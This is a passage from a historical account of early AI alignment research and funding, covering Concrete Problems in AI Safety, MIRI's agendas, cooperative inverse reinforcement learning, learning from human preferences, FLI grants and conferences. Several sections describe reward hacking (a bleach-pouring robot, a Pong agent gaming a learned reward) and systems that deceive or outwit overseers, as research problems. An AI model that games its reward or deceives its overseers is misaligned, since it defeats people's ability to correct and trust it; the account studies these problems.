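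"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued against blaming each case of reward hacking on a careless designer. Suppose a robot usually cleans better when it uses more bleach. If it is rewarded for using bleach, it can increase its reward by pouring bleach down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people use it as a target. Other cases have equally general causes, such as sensors that show only part of a room.

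For scalable oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested that an agent should learn quick substitutes for a time-consuming judgement, and learn when to trust them. A robot could find that a person's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection quite well, and later that visible dirt predicts the person's answer. The paper proposed testing the idea on Atari video games, with the agent seeing its real score only occasionally.

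The paper's contribution was a selection of problems that a student could start on with ordinary tools and explain to a supervisor who had no interest in superintelligence. It reports no experiments, and researchers had already studied some of the problems, especially safe exploration.

### MIRI's machine learning agenda

By July 2016 MIRI had its own machine learning agenda. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, set out eight topics, some about specifying the right objective and others about limiting the damage from a wrong one. Several overlap with *Concrete Problems*, and conversations with Paul Christiano, who co-wrote that paper, had inspired some of them.

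The topic of ambiguity begins with a well-known parable in which the US Army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously well because all the Soviet tanks were photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, so it has learned to recognise brightness. A better system would detect that both explanations fit the photographs and request a label for a tank in the other kind of weather. Taylor and colleagues pointed to an existing method, "Knows What It Knows" learning, which keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data, answers only when they all agree, and otherwise refers the case to a person. Efficient versions existed only for simple kinds of hypothesis, and the method's guarantees require one of the hypotheses to be correct.

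They also questioned whether a cleverer overseer can always supervise a simpler system. A program that writes novels may be much less intelligent than its reader, but copying a book and disguising the result is easier than detecting the copy. Christiano had suggested training such a program to produce a report with each novel, listing the works it drew on. Nobody knew what such reports should contain in general, since the overseer may not anticipate every way a system could cheat.

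Another topic was "mild optimization", or getting a system to do a job well enough without looking for the most extreme way to do it. Jessica Taylor's own proposal, the quantilizer, starts from an ordinary distribution of actions whose expected hidden harm is small, and chooses at random from, say, the best 1%. This makes any action at most 100 times as likely as before, so the expected hidden harm can rise at most a hundredfold. The hard part is finding a distribution whose typical actions are safe and whose top 1% probably includes a solution.

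Like *Concrete Problems*, the agenda included side effects. It added that a system told to build a house with as little impact as possible might build it and then keep the owner out, because an owner who moved in would affect the neighbourhood.

### Theory first or experiments first

The two MIRI agendas and *Concrete Problems* differ mainly in what their authors assumed about future systems. Soares and Fallenstein considered a machine smarter than people that could acquire hardware, rewrite its own software and build other agents. They did not assume that it would resemble the machine learning systems of 2014. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the web page for the retitled agenda, says the agenda takes a formal approach because "little is known about the design or implementation details of such systems". Soares and Fallenstein thought their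 work would be useful whether such machines arrived in ten years or a hundred.

They also expected early smarter-than-human systems to do much of the later research, so they argued that people should concentrate on the problems they could not safely hand over. Corrigibility was the clearest case, because a system with reasons to deceive people should not be trusted to work on it.

Amodei and colleagues assumed more continuity. They discussed reinforcement learning agents and systems that learn from labelled examples, and acknowledged that other kinds of AI were possible. They expected their five problems to get worse as agents became more autonomous and worked in more complicated surroundings. Taylor and colleagues took a position in between, assuming methods similar to those of 2016 but far more capable systems.

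Amodei and colleagues wrote that researchers could discuss accidents without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They described MIRI's studies as more philosophical than their own, with little attention to modern machine learning. A reader commenting on *MIRI's technical research agenda* on LessWrong had earlier raised a related objection. He doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the capability existed, and thought the two had to develop together. In his experience, even a primitive prototype helped greatly in thinking about safety.

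Soares and Fallenstein had already argued against relying on practical experience. They said that engineers who judge a shortcut before they know what it approximates can rely only on intuition, and may be overconfident. A system made of poorly understood shortcuts might become superintelligent, but they thought it unlikely that anyone could align it. Taylor and colleagues had a narrower requirement, that a solution should not depend on the system's ignorance. Yudkowsky had set a similar requirement in 2001.

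The disagreement depends on whether lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones. If they do, experiments are the faster way to learn. If a system behaves differently once it understands its overseers, its good record in a toy world may be misleading. Neither group could settle this in 2016. Soares and Fallenstein answered the charge of irrelevance by arguing that all work done in advance carries that risk, and that waiting would be worse. That is a fair argument for starting early, but not for starting with logical uncertainty in particular.

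The disagreement was mild. Taylor and colleagues called both of the other agendas valuable and expected the problem to need both theoretical and applied research. Amodei and colleagues cited MIRI's work on shutdown and described the problem as interesting in its own right.

### A game in which only the human knows the reward

At Berkeley, Stuart Russell's group worked on his own version of the problem. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) gave value alignment a formal definition. The paper uses an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook to show how a sensible objective can fail. A vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

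Russell had already suggested inverse reinforcement learning as a way to avoid writing the reward by hand, but the usual version assumes that the person behaves as if no robot were watching. Someone making coffee efficiently will not stop to show where the spare coffee is, or explain what happens if the pot stays on the hot plate. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposed a model in which people have a reason to teach.

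"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a two-player game in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on one or more numbers, called θ, that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the human. Because they share a reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning, so teaching and learning don't have to be added as separate goals.

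The paper's example is a small office-supply business. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each item is worth 1, so if she ignores the robot, she makes two staples. The robot then infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot infers from this that she is nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each loses her 0.02 on the items she makes herself but gains her 4.1 on the items the robot makes.

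Choosing staples leads to 92 staples in total, worth 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to a total value of 51. The two are equal when θ = 41/92, or about 0.446, so that is where she should switch. By symmetry, she should make one of each for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92. An expert who ignored the robot would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. The example shows that a perfect demonstration of a task is not always the best way to teach it.

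Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea in simulation. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid on which some areas were worth more than others, and the robot then had to act alone from a random position. In an expert demonstration, the human went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. In an instructive one, the human visited other good areas as well. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots that received instructive demonstrations inferred the rewards more accurately and lost less reward when acting alone.

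The experiment had no human participants, so it does not show that people teach this way. The theory also assumes that both players can follow strategies agreed in advance, which the paper acknowledges is "clearly infeasible in reality". The paper does prove that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a single-agent planning problem with incomplete information, but such problems can still be very hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later reduced the computation exponentially and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational.

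The Berkeley group hoped that machines of this kind would "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along", but Soares and colleagues' point about the drugged population still applies to them. A robot that is uncertain about θ can correct its estimate by watching people, but watching for longer will not help if its designers left what people really want out of the possible values of θ.

### Learning from human preferences

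The cooperative game was mostly theory. A year later, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried a much simpler form of interaction on demanding tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described its method as a special case of the game, in which the human can only state preferences. The method was also close to the experiment on scarce rewards in *Concrete Problems*, and Christiano and Amodei worked on both papers.

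They wanted to train agents on tasks that people can recognise but may not be able to demonstrate or define, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. Three processes run at the same time:

- The agent acts in its environment and learns to maximise the reward that a second neural network, the reward predictor, assigns to its behaviour.
- A person watches pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better, or that they are equally good or impossible to compare.
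- The reward predictor adjusts its estimates to fit the person's choices so far.

To learn from a choice, the predictor needs a rule that connects rewards with preferences. Let R_A be the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, and R_B the sum over clip B. The probability that the person prefers A is then

P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If the sums are 2 for A and 1 for B, the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Sums of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters, as with the Elo ratings of chess players. Training penalises the predictor by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B, so a surprising choice changes the predictor more. People also make careless mistakes, so the researchers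 assumed that 10% of answers are random, which lowers the 0.73 to about 0.71.

Asking a person about every clip would take far too long. The researchers trained several predictors and asked mainly about pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed, so the person saw less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. Answers took three to five seconds on average, and each experiment with real people needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. For the Atari games, the researchers estimated that roughly 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

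"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) first tested its method on tasks that already had a score, which was hidden from the agent. People instead compared pairs of short clips of the agent's behavior and chose the better one. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 of these comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the real reward. With 1,400 artificial comparisons, computed from the real reward, the agents did slightly better than with the reward itself. The experiments also did not end an attempt when a robot fell over, because that would have given the agent information about its goal.

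The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human answers, agents learned a lot on most of them, usually doing as well as or slightly worse than with the same number of artificial answers. In Qbert, the agent failed to get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than a comparable learning algorithm trained on the real score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely scores, but people rewarded it for any progress towards overtaking.

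The method also worked on tasks with no score. The one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright from 900 answers, collected in less than an hour. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 answers. The researchers gave these answers themselves, as they did for two of the eight robot tasks. They also ran each scored task only once with human feedback. The evidence that untrained people could teach an agent is therefore good but limited.

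Collecting all the answers at the start of training caused the predictor to learn only part of the real reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies. This failure bears directly on alignment because it was reward hacking of a learned reward. Asking new questions throughout training prevented it, because people could correct the predictor as the agent's behaviour changed.

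Researchers at OpenAI applied the method to language models, using people's comparisons to train them to summarise text in 2020 and follow instructions in 2022. Known as "reinforcement learning from human feedback", it became a standard part of training chatbots.

### Reward modelling and the reviews of 2018

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (November 2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind made preference learning part of a general plan for aligning agents. They proposed using any kind of feedback from a user to learn what the user wants, and separately training an agent to achieve it. The user only has to judge results and does not need to know how to do the task, so the agent could become much better at it than the user.

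The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that machines can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Most people manage to understand what others want, and machine learning systems had already learned concepts that are hard to define, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. The second is that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may be as hard as finding it, but thought it would hold if the user also asked for an explanation.

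For tasks too complicated for a person to judge alone, they proposed "recursive reward modeling". The user trains an agent on a task simple enough to judge, and that agent then helps the user judge a second agent on a harder task. An agent that reliably checks references, for example, could help someone evaluate another agent's scientific report. Each agent's training depends on the judgements used to train the one before, so the plan works only if errors don't build up. A case like Taylor and colleagues' plagiarist could defeat it, because plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect.

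Leike and colleagues hoped that a good enough reward model would solve a class of problems at once, including side effects and the shutdown problem. They argued that if aligned behaviour is possible, some reward function leads to it. That is true, but it does not show that anyone can learn this function from feedback, which was their first assumption. They did not promise success, and they set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow. They cited MIRI's agendas and *Concrete Problems* together as describing parts of one problem.

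By then, surveys covered much of this work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a general overview of the technique, covered the cooperative game and preference learning under the heading of reward learning. It also described a 2017 follow-up by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which an agent treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted, rather than as a definitive statement of it.

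*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), by Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter, listed the problems that safety researchers had identified, surveyed recent attempts to solve them, and covered forecasts and public policy. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent had been one of the starting points for MIRI's 2014 agenda, and Everitt also co-wrote DeepMind's plan for reward modelling.

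## Early meetings and the first grants, 2008 to 2017

Much of the early effort to persuade people to work on AI alignment took place at small meetings outside the main AI conferences. At one in 2009, leading AI researchers mostly dismissed the danger from highly intelligent machines. Another, in January 2015, led to a $10 million gift within two weeks.

### The AAAI panel

In 2008, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft commissioned a study of AI's long-term future as president of AAAI, the AI researchers' association. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, none from the Singularity Institute or FHI. The panel discussed the subject by email and phone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. Horvitz and Selman chose the place partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975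 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, a technique for modifying genetic material.

One of the panel's three subgroups considered long-term outcomes, including the kind of intelligence explosion that Good had described. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about such an explosion and about any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The subgroup suggested telling the public that these outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. But it saw value in research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce surprises. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that technical work could show how likely one was.

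The other two subgroups dealt with more immediate issues, such as privacy, criminal uses of AI, legal liability for a machine's mistakes, and machines that appear to have feelings. Horvitz and Selman thought the comparison with 1975 was limited. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their experiments, after a sudden advance, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

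The panel's report was an interim summary by its two chairs. They did not count opinions, so it is unclear how many members disagreed with the majority. The programme of IJCAI's *Twenty-first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2009) lists six members as speakers on the panel's work that July. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces that study back to the panel.

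Researchers who wanted to build artificial general intelligence had a small conference series, called AGI, which met in Oxford in December 2012. Laurent Orseau, a French computer scientist, and Mark Ring won a theory prize at the 2011 meeting and an award for the best idea at the 2012 one, according to the participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015). Orseau joined DeepMind in September 2014. Four months later he attended a conference in Puerto Rico that brought AGI researchers together with members of the AAAI panel.

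### Puerto Rico, January 2015

FLI was less than a year old when it held the conference in San Juan. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a co-founder of FLI, paid for the event. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven people on the scientific organising committee, including Horvitz, Selman, Russell, Norvig and all three founders of DeepMind. An invitation from them was much harder for AI researchers to ignore than one from MIRI would have been.

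FLI counted 79 participants. Five had served on the AAAI panel: Selman, Margaret Boden, Thomas Dietterich, Tom Mitchell and David Parkes. Yudkowsky, Soares, Bostrom, Elon Musk and Google's general counsel also attended, along with several students who later worked on alignment, including Paul Christiano.

The programme had four main sessions of about three hours each, on the economic impact of AI, how and when people might create human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. The third covered whether an explosion was "science or fiction", its likely outcomes, and whether "friendly AI" was possible. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke in that session, and Yudkowsky and Shane Legg were on the panel that followed. The organisers left two hours after lunch on the first two days for "free play" and small discussions on the beach.

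In the slides for his talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the 2009 panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action". Its members had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist. He thought a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds in the five years since. He attributed this mainly to machine perception, which had finally begun to work. For decades, researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods that relied on someone to describe the surroundings, because robots could not really see or hear. Once they could, all those methods became more useful, and progress appeared to accelerate.

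Selman saw no consensus on what to do about it. In 1975 the experiments themselves had been dangerous to the researchers and the population, and physical containment had helped. Restricting AI would be much harder, because the same techniques serve good and bad purposes. He thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, for example, but not the face recognition or autonomous control that such drones would use. He preferred safeguards that keep a system's behaviour within acceptable limits.

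Selman was well placed to compare 2009 with 2015, but he was giving an impression, not survey results. The attendance list is even weaker evidence of opinion. It shows that prominent researchers were willing to spend a weekend discussing the question with people they might once have avoided, but not that Mitchell or Dietterich agreed with Bostrom. A few days by the sea with Musk and the founders of DeepMind would have appealed to some people whatever they thought of superintelligence. FLI admitted no journalists and barred everyone from sharing another participant's statements without permission, so outsiders cannot check what most people said.

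### What the open letter asked for

The conference produced an open letter calling for research on how to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". *Making a Difference* (2016), the Future of Life Institute's annual report for 2015, put the number of signatures at over 8,600. The signatories included DeepMind's founders, the heads of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, and scientists from other fields.

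A separate document on research priorities listed the work that the letter had in mind. It divided the technical part into four:

- **Verification:** proving that a system has the formal properties its designers wanted.
- **Validity:** making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does not have unwanted behaviour or consequences.
- **Security:** preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
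- **Control:** keeping meaningful human control over the system once it is running.

Validity is the item closest to the alignment problem, since Wiener's bottle factory would pass verification but fail validity. The 2009 panel had already asked for research on verification. Other priorities, such as the effect of AI on jobs, liability for autonomous vehicles, and privacy, had little to do with alignment.

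This breadth made the letter easy to sign. A researcher who worried about software errors in driverless cars could support every word of it and still think an intelligence explosion was absurd. Thousands of people, some of them very prominent in AI, publicly endorsed research on making AI systems do what people want, but the signatures don't show how many of them feared a superintelligence or would have changed their own research.

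Even so, the letter made the subject respectable, and Musk took it as a professional endorsement. On 15 January, Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reported his gift and quoted him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He agreed with them and was giving FLI $10 million for a worldwide research programme.

### The first competition for grants

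The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015) expected most of Musk's money to go to technical research. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) planned to award about $6 million of it in the first round. Its call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), offered roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for projects of up to three years and up to $1.5 million for a policy research centre. The call excluded work that only made AI more capable and gave priority to research that would still be useful if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities". FLI also wanted projects that the usual government agencies would consider too speculative or too far from the mainstream.

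Applicants had until 1 March to send a summary of a few hundred words and a rough budget. About 300 applied, asking for about $100 million in total. Max Tegmark, FLI's president and a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the response overwhelming, "given the short notice and unusual topic" (Tegmark 2015, *AI grant results*). Reviewers invited roughly the best quarter to write full proposals of up to 15 pages, and a panel met in late June to choose the winners.

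On 1 July FLI announced 37 awards, so about one applicant in eight succeeded. FLI has variously given the total as $7.1 million, about $7 million and, years later, $6.5 million, but the individual amounts in its annual report add up to $6.70 million. Bostrom's policy centre received $1.5 million of that, and four awards for conferences and education came to $449,000. The remaining 32 awards were for research projects and averaged about $149,000 each. The median of all 37 awards was $125,000.

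| Recipient | Award | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | $1,500,000 | A research centre for AI policy |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | $342,727 | Learning what people want by observing them |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | $250,000 | Simple models and formal theory of the alignment problem |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | $227,212 | Learning the preferences of people who plan badly |
| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | $200,000 | Coping with situations that designers did not foresee |
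| Heather Roff, Denver | $136,918 | Human control of autonomous weapons |
| Long Ouyang, Theiss Research | $99,750 | Writing programs from a user's examples |
| Michael Webb, Stanford | $76,318 | The economic transition to AI |
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | $50,000 | Acting as a human overseer would have chosen |

The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes related projects by researchers from different backgrounds. One of them, Evans, wanted to improve existing methods for inferring people's preferences, which assumed that people always choose the best way to get what they want. If someone put off an important task, such a method would infer that they did not care about it. Evans proposed to include procrastination and impulsiveness in the model, then compare the preferences it inferred with people's own judgements.

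Ouyang's proposal in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* was about software that writes a program from a user's brief description. If someone asks for a word beginning with the letter *a*, the software may return "a", which is correct but useless. Ouyang planned to borrow from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how listeners work out what a speaker means. The project concerned the same gap between what people ask for and what they intend as Yudkowsky's story about the Riemann hypothesis, but it didn't require a view on superintelligence.

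The share of the money that went to alignment depends on how strictly one defines the term. Five projects, by Russell, Evans, Fallenstein, Christiano and Kaj Sotala, were directly about human values, interests or oversight. They received about $890,000, or 13% of the total, with $20,000 of that going to Sotala's project. Including three projects on building ethical rules into machines and three on keeping a system's goals stable raises the share to 28%. Most of the rest went to policy, economics, weapons, and the reliability of ordinary AI systems.

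Five of the 25 members of the AAAI panel won awards: Dietterich, Parkes, Selman, Manuela Veloso and Michael Wellman. They may still have shared the panel's scepticism. Veloso's project, for instance, was about getting AI systems to explain their decisions, a kind of work the 2009 report had recommended.

### Open Philanthropy's part

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures had set up, added $1,186,000 to Musk's funding for the 37 awards. Howie Lempel, one of its staff, had been in Puerto Rico and followed the competition from the start. He read the first applications with help from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to the organisation, and concluded that $6 million would not cover all the promising ones.

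The extra money also solved an accounting problem. FLI had to spend Musk's contribution evenly, at $2 million of proposals a year for three years. One-year projects used only the first year's money, so funding any of them would have left some of the later years' money unspent. Lempel helped rearrange the budgets of about ten projects.

Open Philanthropy judged that about eight of the 37 projects would not have been funded without its grant, though FLI might have funded some of them by cutting funding for the others. Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten of them advanced, and four won awards.

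Open Philanthropy was pleased with the choices but had complaints about the process. FLI had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some applicants considered withdrawing because the sums were too small for the effort, and several strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why so few winning projects involved deep learning, or work with large neural networks.

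Small grants paid for little research. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from FHI would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and a website. Many of the three-year projects had about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost.

By April 2017 the winners had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops, according to FLI's figures in Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). One of the workshops was Jacob Steinhardt's, at a leading machine learning conference in 2016. Open Philanthropy thought that four projects were especially likely to help the field grow, and that it might have funded nine others itself. It had also become more worried that researchers would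 describe their existing work as AI safety without changing it. If that was common, the grants paid for less new research than the 43 papers suggest.

The assessment was fairly candid, even though Open Philanthropy was reviewing its own grant and FLI's staff read the text before publication. Lempel thought the results were worth the money but was less sure that they were worth his time. The clearest sign of wider influence involved the National Science Foundation, the main US government funder of computer science. One of its programme directors contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell argued for wording like FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals.

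The next large grant went to Russell, who launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016 with $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy as its main funding. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) said the center would concentrate on value alignment. The grant was 16 times the size of Russell's award from FLI and more than four-fifths of everything FLI had awarded in 2015. It also paid for an institution rather than a project, at a university where Russell could train doctoral students.

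### Washington's workshop, June 2016

Outside this circle, researchers were still sceptical. On 27 and 28 June 2016, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Carnegie Mellon University held a conference called Safety in Artificial Intelligence, the third of four the government had planned on AI. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, had proposed it. Between 70 and 100 people were in the audience at any one time, according to an attendee's account, *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference*. They came from universities, companies, the armed forces and government research agencies, and a few worked on the control problem.

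Most talks were about making existing systems reliable, especially in cars and hospitals. Several speakers feared that an accident would turn the public against AI and dry up research funding. Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon said this could happen within 12 to 24 months. Andrew Grotto of the National Security Council compared the danger to what had happened with genetically modified crops, which Europeans had rejected despite their benefits.

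Horvitz called superintelligence the "elephant in the room" and drew amused reactions. He said scientists would have to engage with the experts who worried about it, but did not say whether he agreed with them. Richard Mallah of FLI spoke about specifying values and how a slight misalignment could have very bad results. He received no questions in the panel afterwards. Amodei, whose *Concrete Problems* had come out six days earlier, had a better way to reach this audience. He described long-term fears as "extreme versions of accident risk" and thought it was too early to work on them directly. In his view, anyone who cared about them should start with the safety of current systems.

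The notes record the writer's surprise that almost nobody took long-term safety seriously, and a suspicion that newspaper articles quoting Musk and Stephen Hawking had made researchers less receptive. The same publicity that helped FLI raise money may have reduced its support among specialists. This is one person's impression, based partly on conversations with about a dozen people, and the writer openly worried about MIRI's cause being sidelined. It is still a useful corrective to FLI's records, which come from events attended by people who had agreed to discuss the subject.

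### OpenAI and Asilomar

In October 2016 OpenAI held an "unconference", a meeting where the participants largely set the agenda, at its new office. Ian Goodfellow, a machine learning researcher, organised it. AI safety had its own session, alongside subjects such as reinforcement learning and generative models. Krakovna (2016), who moderated the session with Soares and Jelena Luketina, wrote in *OpenAI Unconference on Machine Learning* that it turned into introductory questions and answers. Evidently many of the machine learning researchers who came were curious about AI safety but new to it.

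One of them asked how an AI's objective could represent the diverse values of all humanity. The moderators replied that designers face two problems: first getting the system's values into the small range that people could live with, and then finding a fair average within that range. Krakovna thought people tended to overestimate the second problem and underestimate the first, because they notice how human values differ and overlook how much those values have in common.

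FLI held its second large conference at Asilomar in January 2017. CSER (2017) described it as a sequel to the Puerto Rico conference, and all three of CSER's founders took part. By then there was far more research to discuss. Mallah had written FLI's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) for the participants. It was a long map of research topics that borrowed heavily from the 2015 priorities document, both of MIRI's agendas and *Concrete Problems*. Value alignment was a major branch of the map, and included inverse reinforcement learning and Russell's cooperative game. Fifteen people commented on drafts, including Soares, Christiano, Selman and Jan Leike.

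The conference produced 23 principles for AI. Under the one on value alignment, designers of highly autonomous systems should ensure that the systems' goals and behaviour align with human values throughout their operation. In two years FLI had gone from calling for "robust and beneficial" AI in an open letter to using the field's own term in a public statement. Signing the principles was a somewhat stronger commitment than signing the letter, because the value alignment principle specifically addresses highly autonomous systems. But that principle includes no test for whether a system is aligned, and signatories did not have to believe that such systems were close or likely to be catastrophic.

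It also leaves open whose values count. FLI held a smaller workshop on that question in Long Beach, California, in December 2017, with philosophers and social scientists as well as AI researchers. Perry (2017) complained in *The Ethics of Value Alignment Workshop* that the discussion had so far been mainly among technical researchers. One session was about who should have the right to decide when people's values conflict, and another was about how a superintelligence's values should change over time. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had helped devise the cooperative game at Berkeley, spoke about the ethics of machines that manipulate people.

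## Workshops at mainstream AI conferences, 2015 to 2018

Researchers who wanted a day on alignment at an established AI conference had to convince the organisers that enough people would be interested, whereas FLI chose the guests and subjects of its own meetings. From 2015 they succeeded several times, mostly with workshops whose titles referred to ethics or reliability. The workshop with "aligned" in its title met in Long Beach in December 2017, the same month that FLI held its small meeting there on the ethics of value alignment.

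### How a workshop gets onto the programme

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, abbreviated NIPS until 2018 and NeurIPS since, invites researchers to propose workshops. For the December 2017 workshops, researchers had until 17 July to apply, according to the *NIPS 2017 Call for Post-Conference Symposia & Workshops*. Workshops could cover any subject "relevant to an appreciable fraction of the NIPS community", and the call encouraged controversial issues and open problems. Workshops that accepted outside papers and left time for discussion had a better chance of being selected. The conference provided free registration for four people per day but did not pay speakers' travel costs, so some workshops looked for sponsors.

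The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) had stricter financial rules. It charged a separate fee for its 2017 workshops and could cancel any that attracted too few people to cover their costs.

A workshop's place on the programme shows that the organisers expected an audience. It is much weaker evidence of what other attendees thought of the subject, because large conferences have room for many subjects. NIPS listed 28 workshops for 9 December 2016 alone.

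Some workshops return every year under the same name, though their organisers still have to apply each time. OPT, a workshop on optimisation for machine learning, had met at NIPS since 2008. Its organisers still sent the workshop chairs a proposal for its tenth anniversary, and NeurIPS posted it with the 2017 programme. They could point to overcrowded rooms and a book that had grown out of the first three meetings.

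A track is part of the main conference, with its own chairs and criteria. Reviewers judge full papers, and the accepted papers appear in the official proceedings. Creating a track for a subject is therefore a larger commitment for a conference than hosting a one-day workshop on it.

### The ethics workshops

The first workshop on AI and Ethics met in Austin, Texas, on 25 January 2015, three weeks after FLI's conference in Puerto Rico. It was one of 16 workshops at that year's AAAI conference, according to *Reports on the 2015 AAAI Workshop Series* (2015). The previous October, MIRI had announced in *New paper* (2014) that the workshop had accepted "Corrigibility", the study of the shutdown button.

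Most of the other work was about how a machine should make moral choices. One presenter wrote in the University of Liverpool's account, *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics*, that nearly all the talks used the same dilemma, in which a train will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Some participants asked whether a computer advising that person could lie by saying the second track was empty. Michael and Susan Anderson considered how serious a missed dose of medicine must be before a machine looking after a patient at home should report it. The Liverpool group had worked on a robot that would deliberately bump into someone to stop them from falling into a hole. A separate "ethical layer" filtered the robot's options, and the group had proved that the filter worked as its programmer intended.

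Many participants in this discussion favoured a machine that assigns a single value to each option and picks the highest. The Liverpool account noted that, during training, such a machine might avoid situations in which a person would make it choose an option it scored lower. It cited MIRI's paper "Corrigibility" as work on this problem. The paper had found readers outside MIRI's circle, although it was one of many contributions to a programme that also covered the teaching of ethics and a ban on autonomous weapons.

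Alignment had a much larger share of the second workshop, held at AAAI in Phoenix on 13 February 2016. The provisional schedule in the Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) lists three afternoon sessions called "AI & Safety", with 13 talks. Max Tegmark and Richard Mallah opened them by describing FLI's grants programme, which had funded at least five of the speakers. Russell spoke on value alignment, Benja Fallenstein on MIRI's agenda and Paul Christiano on human oversight. That morning, Jessica Taylor presented her quantilizer, and Toby Walsh, who had edited the papers of the 2015 workshop, gave a talk called "Why the Technological Singularity May Never Happen".

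Walsh and MIRI were both on the programme again at IJCAI that year. The programme of the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* lists Nate Soares's talk on the value learning problem directly after Walsh's "The Singularity May Never Be Near". AAAI's workshop series continued in San Francisco in February 2017. The morning talks listed in *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* included one on teaching ethics to AI practitioners and one on social attitudes to "AI rebellion".

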